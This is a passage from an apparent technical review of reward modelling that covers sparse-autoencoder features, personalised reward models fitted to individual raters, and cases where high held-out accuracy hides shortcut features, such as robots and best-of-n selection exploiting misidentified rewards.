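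This is a large effect for so few labels, but 46.2% is still low. Published reward models trained on other data often score above 80% on the same questions. Relabelling also doesn't make the model better at predicting what Arena users choose, since it replaces their choices with the researchers' judgment of what they should have chosen. The feature showed that the problem existed and which pairs to change. Once someone knows to look for refusals, a language model or a simple classifier might find the same pairs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods matched sparse autoencoders at identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

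### Fitting one feature to each person

Named features also let developers choose which preferences to personalise. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's weight varied between annotators in the Community Alignment dataset. The preference for paragraphs over lists varied most, with an average weight of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with a standard deviation of 0.22 for the next most variable feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

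The researchers fitted shared weights on annotators with few comparisons. For each of the others, they adjusted the weight on paragraphs using 1 to 16 of that person's conversations and tested the result on the rest. A penalty kept the personal weight close to the shared one. Its strength was one over the variance between people, so the model would need much more evidence to adjust a preference that varies little.

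With 16 conversations, AUC improved by up to 1.1%. With only a few conversations, choosing those whose answers differed most in layout worked better than choosing at random. The gain is small, and Movva and colleagues acknowledge that less transparent methods (covered in the next section) may achieve more. The advantage is that the builder can adapt the layout to each user while keeping the weights on political content the same for everyone.

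### SARM: a reward model with sparse features inside

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) present SARM, a design that uses sparse features to score each answer separately. They build it in two stages.

1. They run 50 million text sequences through Llama 3 and train a sparse autoencoder on the hidden states from the middle layer, using only the last token of each sentence. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the dictionary has 65,536 features, of which up to 192 are active at once.
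2. They discard the layers above the middle one and put a linear head on the sparse features. They freeze the part of the autoencoder that computes the activations, and train the head and the remaining Llama layers on about 80,000 comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

An answer's score is the sum of its active features, each multiplied by its weight, so a reader can see how much each feature contributed. The table shows overall scores on RewardBench 2.

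| Reward model | Parameters | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SARM, lower half of the 8B Llama | 4.3 billion | 73.6 |
| The same, autoencoder trained on all tokens | 4.3 billion | 71.5 |
| The same, random weights replacing the autoencoder's | 4.3 billion | 68.4 |
| SARM, lower half of the 3B Llama | 2.0 billion | 62.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 billion | 71.8 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 72.5 |

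The score of 73.6 shows that a reward model with sparse features can compete with ordinary ones, but not that the features improved it. SARM and Skywork-Llama-8B differ in depth and training as well as features, and more than two thirds of SARM's lead over Skywork-Llama-8B comes from Ties, one of the benchmark's six categories. The comparison lacks a control with an ordinary linear head on the same middle layer, trained in the same way. However, the result with random weights suggests that the pretrained autoencoder helps.

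SARM does not reduce the number of labels needed, and it reduces the number of trained parameters only slightly, since about 4 billion are still trained. In the preprint version of the paper, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of layer affected the smaller Llama's score far more than the size of the dictionary did. Moving the autoencoder from layer 7 to layer 14 raised the score from 36.2 to 62.5. When the dictionary varied from 8 to 32 times the size of the hidden state, the score stayed between 62.5 and 63.9.

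After training, GPT-4o named each feature based on texts that activated it. A feature named "Harmful actions and advice" has a negative weight. Another, named "Ethical considerations", has a positive weight. One of its three example texts is a stock offer to answer further questions, so the name may make the reward model look more principled than it is.

The weights are also easy to edit. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, the scores of good answers to safety prompts rose and other scores barely changed. They show the shift in the distribution of scores but don't report its effect on accuracy.

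### SparseRM: 256 directions and 1,000 labels

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li et al., 2025) keeps the language model frozen and uses autoencoders published by other researchers. It counts how often each dictionary feature is active in chosen and in rejected answers, then selects the 128 features most associated with chosen answers and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. The reward model's input is the projection of the answer's hidden state onto each of these 256 feature directions. Its head is a small neural network with about 132,000 weights, less than 1% of the number of parameters trained in the fine-tuned reward models it is compared with.

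SparseRM was trained on about 1,000 labelled pairs for each of three tasks. With Gemma-2-9B as the language model, it was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of the fine-tuned reward models on the two safety tasks. Comparing it with small heads that take other inputs is more informative about the representation.

| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-teaming | TruthfulQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
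| Full hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Sparse activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Selecting 256 directions reduced accuracy very little compared with using the full hidden state, but it didn't improve accuracy even with only 1,000 labels. The sparse activations did about as well as random directions. Evidently, most of the information was easy to read from the hidden state in almost any form. The tasks are also easier than choosing between two reasonable answers, because they compare true answers with false ones or safe answers with unsafe ones. In three of the four red-teaming examples that Liu and colleagues print, the preferred answer is much longer than the rejected one, so length alone might predict some of the labels.

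SparseRM did slightly better than the full hidden state when Liu and colleagues used each to filter a language model's training pairs. On SafeRLHF, the resulting model scored 79.9% with SparseRM and 78.7% with the full hidden state. SparseRM's advantage on the other tasks was 0.9 and 0.3 points. They take this as evidence that the selected directions generalize better to new kinds of text. They may be right, but the differences are small, and they reported the best of five training rounds, chosen using the same evaluation.

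SparseRM also loses some of the transparency that motivates using sparse features. All 256 projections are generally nonzero, and the neural network can combine them in any way, so no feature has a single weight that a person can read or edit.

### Whether the names are worth the lost accuracy

The loss in accuracy ranges from nearly zero in SparseRM to 0.2 AUC for Movva and colleagues' features on HH-RLHF. Named features give the builder a list of likely reasons for people's choices, but the list is useful only if the names are accurate. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) give a reason to doubt that they are in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values and found that the resulting features scored almost as well as fully trained ones on a standard measure of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90). In a test with known true features, three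 of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them. Movva and colleagues' comparison with principal components is helpful but doesn't include random baselines of this kind.

*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) raises another criticism, that autoencoders learn their features without regard to the reward, so the features may not be relevant to people's preferences. Movva and colleagues' lists partly support this, since 62 of their 160 named features did not significantly predict choices. But because the features don't depend on labels, they can show how the answers in a dataset differ, and so which preferences it can measure, before anyone pays for labels.

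Named features can improve a reward model's predictions when they guide the fit instead of replacing the embedding. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) pairs each named dimension with a vector in the model's representation and uses a penalty to pull the fitted preferences towards these vectors. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, this made predictions of held-out choices more accurate. Letting participants correct their inferred preferences improved accuracy further. A sensible alternative is to score options with the more accurate model and fit a sparse one to the same comparisons for inspection. The gap between their AUCs then shows how much of the predictable preference the named features don't capture.

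### Why a predictive feature need not cause the choice

Suppose people care only about completeness and choose the more complete answer 80% of the time. If the answer with headings is the more complete one in 75% of pairs, it wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. Headings then appear to raise the win rate from 35% to 65%, although they don't influence anyone's choice. A regression that controls for length doesn't remove this effect, because two answers of equal length can differ in completeness.

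Community Alignment has a real case that may be similar. Mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, yet 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In the examples, people asked for things like an outfit for a formal event, and one answer lectured them on renting or buying second-hand. Movva and colleagues think the annotators rejected such answers because the advice was irrelevant. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability, even in answers to people who asked about it.

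Removing pairs that have an obvious alternative explanation is a partial check. Arena users also tended to choose answers with sexual content, possibly only because they disliked refusals. The effect stayed the same when Movva and colleagues dropped every pair in which either answer explicitly refused, so refusals are an unlikely explanation, though others remain possible.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) defines the quantity a builder would want instead, which is the average change in preference when one feature changes and all the others stay constant. A builder can estimate it directly by writing pairs of answers that differ only in the named feature and asking people to choose between them. *SteerRM* (2026) applies a related method to the reward model itself. It generates pairs of answers that differ in format, finds the sparse features that respond to the difference, and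 suppresses them during scoring without retraining the model. Such pairs can show that a reward model responds to format, but finding out whether it should requires asking people to choose between the answers.

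## Predicting the choices of people who disagree

An ordinary reward model treats all comparisons as if one person had made them. When people want different things, their combined choices may not fit any set of scores, however well the features describe the options. If the builder knows who made each choice, one remedy is to use the same features for everyone but give each person their own weights.

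### Three consistent people without a consistent ranking

Suppose Ann ranks three options A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Each always chooses by their own ranking. Two of the three choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. The pooled choices form a Condorcet cycle, in which each option beats the next with probability 2/3.

Predicting each pair separately could give the right answer 2/3 of the time. A reward model can't do this because its scores put the options in an order. The order A, B, C gives the right prediction 2/3 of the time for A against B and for B against C, but only 1/3 of the time for A against C. If all three pairs are equally common, this order's accuracy is 5/9, or 56%. Of the six possible orders, three reach 5/9 and the other three reach only 4/9.

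The Bradley–Terry fit may not even find one of the better orders. Each option wins half of its comparisons, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its log loss is 0.693 nats, compared with 0.637 for predictions that use the true 2/3 probabilities. In a real sample, small chance differences would break the tie, and the resulting order would be bad about as often as good.

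The noise ceiling here is 67% for a model that doesn't know who is choosing and 100% for one that does. If a learning curve levelled off at 56%, adding features of the options could not raise it, although the plateau would look like a sign of missing features.

### Embedding loss and agreement cost

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. For a pair of options A and B, the split uses three probabilities:

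- p is the chance that a randomly drawn person chooses A over B.
- q is the average of p over all pairs with the same two feature vectors as A and B, which is the best prediction the features allow.
- σ(r(A) − r(B)) is the reward model's prediction.

For every reward model that computes its scores from these features,

excess loss = average KL(p ‖ q) + average KL(q ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B))).

The excess loss is the model's expected log loss minus that of someone who knows every p. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra log loss from predicting q when the true probability is p. Dong and colleagues call the average of KL(p ‖ q) the embedding loss, because it comes from options that the features don't distinguish. The other average is the agreement cost, part of which remains even with the best head if no set of scores can produce all the q's at once.

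They illustrate this with the 2/3 cycle, describing A as (1, 0), B as (0, 1) and C as (1, 1). If the reward model receives only the first number, it cannot distinguish A from C. A beats B with probability 2/3 and C beats B with probability 1/3, so q is 1/2. The embedding loss is then 0.057 nats per comparison, and the agreement cost is zero because equal scores match q exactly. If the model receives both numbers, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057 nats, so the total is the same.

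### Whether a middle-sized description is best

Dong and colleagues argue that richer features reduce the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, so a description of intermediate size is often best. They tested this on synthetic data and three real preference datasets: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and people's judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They converted the ratings and rankings into pairwise choices and described each item with a pretrained sentence encoder. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They estimated both the loss and the cost on the full datasets, not on held-out pairs.

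However, adding features can't raise the lowest attainable expected loss, because a head can ignore the new features and score every option as before. With the best head, the agreement cost therefore can't rise by more than the embedding loss falls.

Suppose people compare, two at a time, a week in Paris with free breakfast, the same week without breakfast, and a week in Rome without breakfast. Suppose also that nine in ten prefer Paris with breakfast to Paris without, but people split 50/50 between Rome and either Paris trip. The table shows the losses in nats per comparison if the three pairs are equally common.

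| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakfast | 0.068 | 0 | 0.068 |
| Breakfast and city | 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Breakfast and city, with Dong and colleagues' restriction | 0 | 0.123 | 0.123 |

Adding the city raises the agreement loss but lowers the total loss. This example has no cycle, so a single ranking (Paris with breakfast, then Rome, then Paris without breakfast) predicts every pair as accurately as possible. Disagreement can therefore increase the log loss of a single score without reducing its accuracy.

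The last row shows one way a richer description can do worse. Dong and colleagues' theorems cover only reward models whose predictions are never more lopsided than q. This condition is severe here, though they call it mild. People split evenly between Rome and each Paris trip, so under this condition all three options must get the same score, and the model can't predict the preference for breakfast. Ordinary reward models don't have this restriction.

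Even with the restriction, the theorems don't show that a middle size is best. When Dong and colleagues combine the two parts, they get a lower bound of the form

excess loss ≥ C − k·e,

where C depends on how common strong cycles are, e is the average squared difference between p and q, and k is at least 22. Richer features reduce e, so this bound rises steadily and has no minimum in the middle. It is lowest for coarse features because it is weakest there, not because their loss is low. An appendix adds an upper bound, but the two bounds together don't locate the minimum of the loss itself.

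The minimum in the experiments probably comes from inexact fitting. In another appendix, Dong and colleagues describe fitting one free score for each group of items with the same feature vector, and they don't mention the restriction. If each finer grouping only splits the groups of a coarser one, its scores can reproduce any coarser fit, so with exact fitting the total could not rise as the groups got finer. The researchers fitted the scores by gradient descent with a decaying step size, and don't report the number of steps or any check for convergence. Finer groupings have more scores to fit, each with a smaller share of the comparisons, so the same number of steps may leave them further from the optimum. The decomposition counts that shortfall as agreement cost. Starting each finer fit from the scores of the coarser one would test this explanation. In the real datasets, the minimum could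 instead arise because the groups weren't nested, since the paper describes nested groups only for the synthetic data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, produced similar curves. The test kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, without refitting them for each description. These curves therefore don't show which description would be best after fitting.

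Some of the measured loss in agreement may also be sampling noise. If three options are equally good and each pair gets one vote, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time.

A medium-sized description can still be the best choice because of estimation error. These tests didn't measure that error because they used no held-out comparisons. Disagreement between people is a reason to expect less from richer features, but not to avoid them.

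Dong and colleagues also argue that training the encoder and head together won't find the best balance. Their proof concerns repeated rounds in which the answers shift towards those that score well, and the process can settle only when all the remaining answers have the same score. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total excess loss rose. The result doesn't apply to fine-tuning on a fixed set of comparisons, because the answers don't shift.

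### Shared features with personal weights

A single score fails for Ann, Ben and Cleo because it has to represent three different rankings. The remedy is to describe the options in the same way for everyone but let each person weight the features differently:

r_h(A) = w_h · φ(A).

Here φ(A) is the feature vector of option A, and w_h is person h's weight vector. Two features are enough to produce the cycle. Suppose A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (−1, −1).

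| Person | Weights | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Ben | (−3, 2) | −3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | (1, −3) | 1 | −3 | 2 |

These scores predict every choice of all three people, but they don't determine which option to pick if all three must receive the same one. Averaging the scores gives each option zero. Personal weights also can't represent a cycle within one person's choices.

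Fitting personal weights on an existing embedding would require each new user to supply enough comparisons to learn thousands of weights. Movva and colleagues instead adjusted each annotator's weight on one named feature, as the previous section described. The methods below learn a short list of features from many people's choices, so fitting a new user's weights takes few comparisons.

### How the Reward Feature Model works

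Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call their version the Reward Feature Model. It takes four steps:

1. Collect comparisons and record an anonymous identifier for the person (the rater) who made each one.
2. Replace the last layer of a language model with d outputs, which serve as the features.
3. Train the language model and all the raters' weight vectors together, using the usual Bradley–Terry loss with each rater's own weights.
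4. For a new user, freeze the features and fit only that user's d weights to their comparisons.

Step 3 doesn't require raters to explain their choices. Step 4 is an ordinary logistic regression. If d, the number of features, is too large, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, and the features may then be of little use for new raters.

### Why many raters help

Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's average loss on the training comparisons can be from its expected loss across the whole population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

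(1/(3m)) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V₁/n + V₂))], with g = ln(2/δ).

V₁ is the variance of the loss within one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V₂ is the variance between people's average losses. The bound assumes the loss is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The table uses illustrative values of V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with 10,000 comparisons in every row.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Bound on the gap |
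| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

Extra comparisons from the same raters reduce only V₁/n. With ten raters, the bound stays at 0.27 even if each makes unlimited comparisons, because ten people may not represent the population. Adding raters shrinks the bound towards zero.

For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different rater, but this trains personal weights poorly. If a rater makes only one comparison, some weight vector will explain it perfectly under almost any features, so the comparison doesn't help identify which features are useful. The bound doesn't account for this problem because it applies to a model fixed in advance. A sensible compromise is to recruit many raters and ask each for at least several comparisons.

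Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound for a model chosen using the data, with a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. If everyone has the same preferences, personal weights add candidates without lowering the best attainable loss, so a single reward model is the better choice. If people disagree, personal weights can lower that loss considerably. For example, if 51% of people always prefer one answer and 49% always prefer the other, a single score can be right at most 51% of the time, while a personal model could always be right.

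### Results on 500 simulated users

Barreto and colleagues simulated users so that they could control how much the users disagreed. They computed 13 properties of each chatbot answer, such as its length, its share of adjectives and the share of its words that also appear in the prompt. Each simulated user likes or dislikes each property, which allows 8,192 different users, and always chooses the answer with the higher total score. In the standard setting, a user liked each property with a probability of 70%. The training set had 60,829 pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, with choices by 60 simulated users. The language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, had to learn its own 32 features without access to the 13 properties.

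The test used 500 new users and 985 new pairs of answers.

| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A single pooled reward model reached 62.6%, so personal weights fitted to five or fewer comparisons were less accurate than the pooled model. The crossover point is uncertain because accuracy rose by 11.6 points between 5 and 10 comparisons, which is oddly steep next to the 1.4-point gain between 3 and 5. The simulated users never make mistakes, so the noise ceiling is 100%, and the features or the fitted weights evidently still failed to capture much of the users' preferences after 90 comparisons.

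Accuracy also rose as the number of training raters increased from 20 to 100. Barreto and colleagues lengthened training in proportion, to keep training per rater about the same, so the result doesn't show that more raters are better for a fixed number of comparisons. When they made users' tastes more varied, the pooled model did much worse, while the Reward Feature Model with at least 32 features lost almost no accuracy.

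Both models also selected the best of up to 40 answers for each prompt. The simulated users preferred the Reward Feature Model's choice more often than the pooled model's, and the difference grew with the number of answers. The personal weights for this test came from 30 comparisons per user.

### Features learned without telling raters apart

An approach that needs less compute is to train an ordinary reward model on everyone's choices, freeze it, and fit a new linear head for each user. Barreto and colleagues tested this with ten comparisons per user.

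| Model | Weights fitted per user | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled reward model | none | 62.6% |
| Pooled model's features, personal linear head | 1,024 | 62.9% |
| Reward Feature Model | 32 | 70.5% |

The personal linear head was hardly better than the pooled model. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters can't capture how people differ. This is plausible, because training on pooled choices doesn't reward the network for emphasising properties that some people like and others dislike. But the experiment also changes the number of weights, and ten comparisons are very few for fitting 1,024 weights. Reducing the pooled features to 32 principal components and tuning a penalty would have been a closer control.

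Other ways of adapting to users did worse. Training a small neural network on top of the frozen language model, together with the personal weights, gave an accuracy of 55.4% with three hidden layers and 52.4% with five. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, performed at about chance when given ten of a user's choices in their prompt. The simulated tastes may partly explain this, because few real users care about the share of vowels in an answer. Newer language models might also make better use of the examples.

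### Reward models in place of users

In a further test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated users with published reward models trained on human choices. Eight of these labelled UltraFeedback, and ten had already scored the answers in PersonalLLM, a dataset for personalisation research. In each round, one reward model served as the new user and the others as the raters. With 50 comparisons from the new user, the Reward Feature Model matched or significantly beat both the pooled model and the personal linear head in most cases.

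These preferences are more realistic than a taste for adverbs, but each reward model reflects the average choices of many people. Such averages tend to agree, so Barreto and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority. The gains therefore apply to unusually contested pairs and would be smaller on ordinary data. On the other hand, the features came from only seven or nine raters, far fewer than the theory recommends. They expect a larger advantage with real individuals, but didn't test the method on any.

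### LoRe on real individuals

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, did test a very similar method on real individuals. They passed each answer through a frozen reward model from Skywork to get an embedding of 4,096 numbers. They then learned a linear map from this embedding to a few basis rewards, together with each person's weights. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, so a person's score for an answer is a weighted average of its basis rewards.

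Bose and colleagues used two datasets. The first, PRISM, contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. After removing people with fewer than six conversations, they learned the basis rewards from 643 participants and tested on 643 others, fitting each new participant's weights to about four comparisons. The second dataset contains choices that 40 paid workers made between summaries of Reddit posts. They learned the basis rewards from 20 of the workers, with 100 or 150 comparisons from each, and fitted weights for each of the other 20 using 50 comparisons.

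The table shows accuracy on the new people's remaining comparisons, averaged over 20 random splits. The baselines are two earlier methods. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a network to turn a person's choices into a description of that person, and PAL scores an answer by its distance from the person's ideal point.

| Model | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training worker | Reddit, 150 per training worker |
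| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork reward model, unchanged | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Pooled linear head | 61.0% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| VPL | 58.2% | 62.1% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 59.0% | 64.9% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 66.2% | 66.7% |

The results suggest a correction to Barreto and colleagues' conclusion. LoRe's encoder also learned from pooled choices, yet its embeddings contained enough information about how people differ. LoRe added a linear map, trained with rater identities, that reduced each embedding's 4,096 numbers to a few directions. Rater identities may therefore matter more for selecting features than for training the encoder.

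A gain of ten points from about four comparisons per person is surprisingly large, especially since the Reward Feature Model, given five, did worse than a pooled model. LoRe's restriction on the weights may help, because a weighted average of sensible rewards is still fairly sensible even when the weights are badly estimated. If so, part of the gain doesn't come from personalisation. LoRe might beat the pooled head even if everyone had the same weights, for example because it trains differently. But accuracy rose steadily as Bose and colleagues gave LoRe more of a person's comparisons, so at least some of the gain does come from personalisation. Testing LoRe with each participant's weights swapped for another participant's would show how much.

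The pooled baseline on PRISM was also fairly weak. In *PEBS* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned as a pooled reward model reached 64.0% on 278 PRISM participants who were not in its training data. It was trained on 21,474 pairs, nearly nine times as many as LoRe had. LoRe's 71.0% is still well above 64.0%, although the two studies selected participants and test pairs differently.

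On the Reddit summaries, LoRe's lead over the pooled head shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the training workers supplied 150 comparisons each instead of 100. The workers had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, and half of those were available for training. A pooled model trained on all the available pairs might close the rest of the gap. People may also disagree less about what makes a good summary than about the topics in PRISM, many of which are contested.

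Bose and colleagues also simulated 1,000 new users, each with nine comparisons, whose tastes were weighted mixtures of ten reward models. When these tastes differed most, LoRe predicted 93.3% of choices correctly and the pooled head predicted 86.4%. When they differed least, the figures were 96.1% and 93.1%. This fits the theory that personal weights matter more when people disagree more, but the simulated tastes had exactly the structure that LoRe assumes.

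### Fewer questions for each new user

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same kind of personal score and focus on making it easier to fit. Training the features and weights together is harder than fitting either alone because the result depends on the starting values. To set these values, they apply a standard factorisation (singular value decomposition) to a matrix of people and pairs that records who chose what. They also penalise large personal weights. Without either measure, results varied more from run to run.

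The factorisation isn't unique. Scores stay the same if a feature is doubled and everyone's weight on it is halved, or if the features are mixed in any invertible way and the weights change to match. A single learned feature therefore has no fixed meaning, and a builder who wants to name the features has to choose a mixture first. Shenfeld and colleagues used principal components, which GPT-4 labelled with names such as "Informal vs. Formal".

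For each new user, the method picks the question whose answer it is least certain of, given that user's earlier answers. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 answers per user, using more than six features helped little. Language models played the users in these tests, even for PRISM. The method needs prompts that several people have judged to learn its features, and the real PRISM data have almost none.

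They also recruited 28 volunteers, who each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices determined the volunteer's weights. In the last 15, one answer came from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This experiment doesn't measure how accurately the reward model predicts choices between existing answers. It also didn't compare the adapted answers with ones adapted to another volunteer's weights, so some of the adaptations may have been improvements that most people would like.

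### Deciding whether to use personal weights

The Reward Feature Model's low accuracy with five or fewer comparisons shows the risk of fitting each user from scratch. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) makes the same criticism of LoRe and of Shenfeld and colleagues' method, which estimate each user's weights without using other users' weights or tracking the estimates' uncertainty. A simple improvement is to apply Movva and colleagues' penalty, which pulls personal weights towards the shared ones, to every feature. A user with no comparisons then gets roughly the pooled model's predictions.

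Pooled models may be especially poor at judging chatbot answers tailored to a particular user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), pooled reward models' scores for such answers had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. The trained annotators agreed only moderately, so part of the shortfall comes from noise or disagreement that no single score could predict.

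If the existing data include rater identifiers, a builder can estimate the benefit before collecting anything new:

1. Hold out whole people, and set aside some of each one's comparisons for testing.
2. Learn a few shared features, perhaps six to 32, from the remaining people.
3. Fit each held-out person's weights to 5, 10 and 30 of their other comparisons, with a penalty that pulls the weights towards the average.
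4. Compare the test accuracy with that of average weights on the same features, and with that of weights taken from a randomly chosen other person.

The gain from using a person's own weights instead of average weights is the benefit of personalisation, because the features are the same in both cases. If someone else's weights predict the person's choices just as well, the model hasn't learned anything specific to that person. Each new user would have to supply enough comparisons for the gain to appear, which may be more than many are willing to give.

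## Checking what a higher held-out accuracy means

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so a shortcut feature, one that people don't care about but that correlates with their choices, predicts choices in both sets. It can raise held-out accuracy and still make the reward worse, because choosing or training for high scores favours options that combine features in ways the comparisons rarely covered.

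### A 90% accurate model that picks padding

Suppose a language model writes three kinds of answer. Out of every 37, 18 are thorough (long, quality 2), 18 are brief (short, quality 1) and one is padded (very long, quality 0). Each comparison pairs two random answers of different kinds, and people always choose the better one. In 90% of pairs, a thorough answer is compared with a brief one, so the longer answer is better. A reward model that scores answers only by length, with longer answers scoring higher, is therefore right on 90% of both training and test pairs.

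A second reward model detects padding but doesn't distinguish a thorough answer from a brief one. It is always right on 10% of pairs and right half the time on the other 90%, so its accuracy is 55%. The table shows which answer each model selects in best-of-n.

| Candidates | Length model picks padding | Average quality, length model (90% accurate) | Average quality, padding detector (55% accurate) |
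| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3% | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.74 | 1.50 |
| 16 | 35% | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| 64 | 83% | 0.35 | 1.50 |

The length model does better with up to 10 candidates, but it does worse with more than 10 because a larger pool is more likely to contain a padded answer. The problem could be worse with reinforcement learning, which can make padded answers common.

Selecting on a shortcut can work. If length and quality were jointly normal and agreed in 90% of pairs, their correlation would be 0.95, and picking the longest candidate would keep 95% of the gain from picking the best one, for any number of candidates. The result depends on how good the highest-scoring candidates are, and a random test set contains few of them.

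### Irrelevant features in accurate models

Researchers use the term "causal confusion" for reliance on misleading correlations. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game in which the coin was always on the right, so the player could learn to run right instead of learning to fetch the coin.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks. A program compared the robots' movements using a known true reward, and a small neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

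| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing robots higher than the successful ones, so the fault was in the rewards, not in how the robots trained on them.

In the reaching task, the features included the speed of the arm's joints, which has no effect on the true reward. Fast movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the network learned to add a small bonus for speed. The robot then spun its arm much faster than in any of the comparisons, which made the bonus large. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the robot's performance but raised held-out accuracy only slightly.

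Removing irrelevant features did not help with feeding, where the main error involved a relevant feature. The spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a low signed distance instead of a low absolute distance, and the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head. In a separate feeding experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. Only the reward model needed this information, since a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it.

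Validation accuracy did little to predict this. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse robots than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. However, these robots trained for a million steps, which probably exploits a reward's errors much more than choosing among 16 candidates does.

The encoder can also affect which shortcut a head learns. Two thirds of the altered captions in Li and colleagues' training pairs were the same length as the original, but the linear heads still used length. On a safety category where length largely determined the result, the head on the 2-billion-parameter encoder scored 99.8% and the head on the 8-billion-parameter encoder scored 18.7%. In the preliminary runs, the scores the heads assigned fell with length on the smaller encoder (a correlation of −0.57) and rose with length on the larger one (+0.44).

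### Equal benchmark scores, different choices

Li and colleagues also trained two heads on the same frozen features but with different sets of altered captions. CLIP, the image–caption matching network, could detect the alterations in one set but not the other. The heads nearly tied on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. They scored 72.0% and 78.4% on the hallucination pairs of VL-RewardBench, but the order reversed on its reasoning pairs, at 63.4% and 56.8%.

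If the heads disagreed on a quarter of the 749 hallucination pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The cause of the difference is less clear. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and the alterations it missed came later in the text. The two training sets therefore differed in where the error appeared as well as how visible it was.

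In a best-of-16 test, the heads picked answers to 500 hard questions about images. The likelihood score in the table is an untrained baseline that ranks answers by the probability the 2B language model assigns to them.

| Method of choosing | Correct, answers from 2B model | Correct, answers from 8B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's default answer | 68.4% | 64.8% |
| Most common of the 16 answers | 73.6% | 66.8% |
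| Likelihood score | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Head on 2B encoder | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Head on 8B encoder | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Perfect choice | 94.0% | 88.4% |

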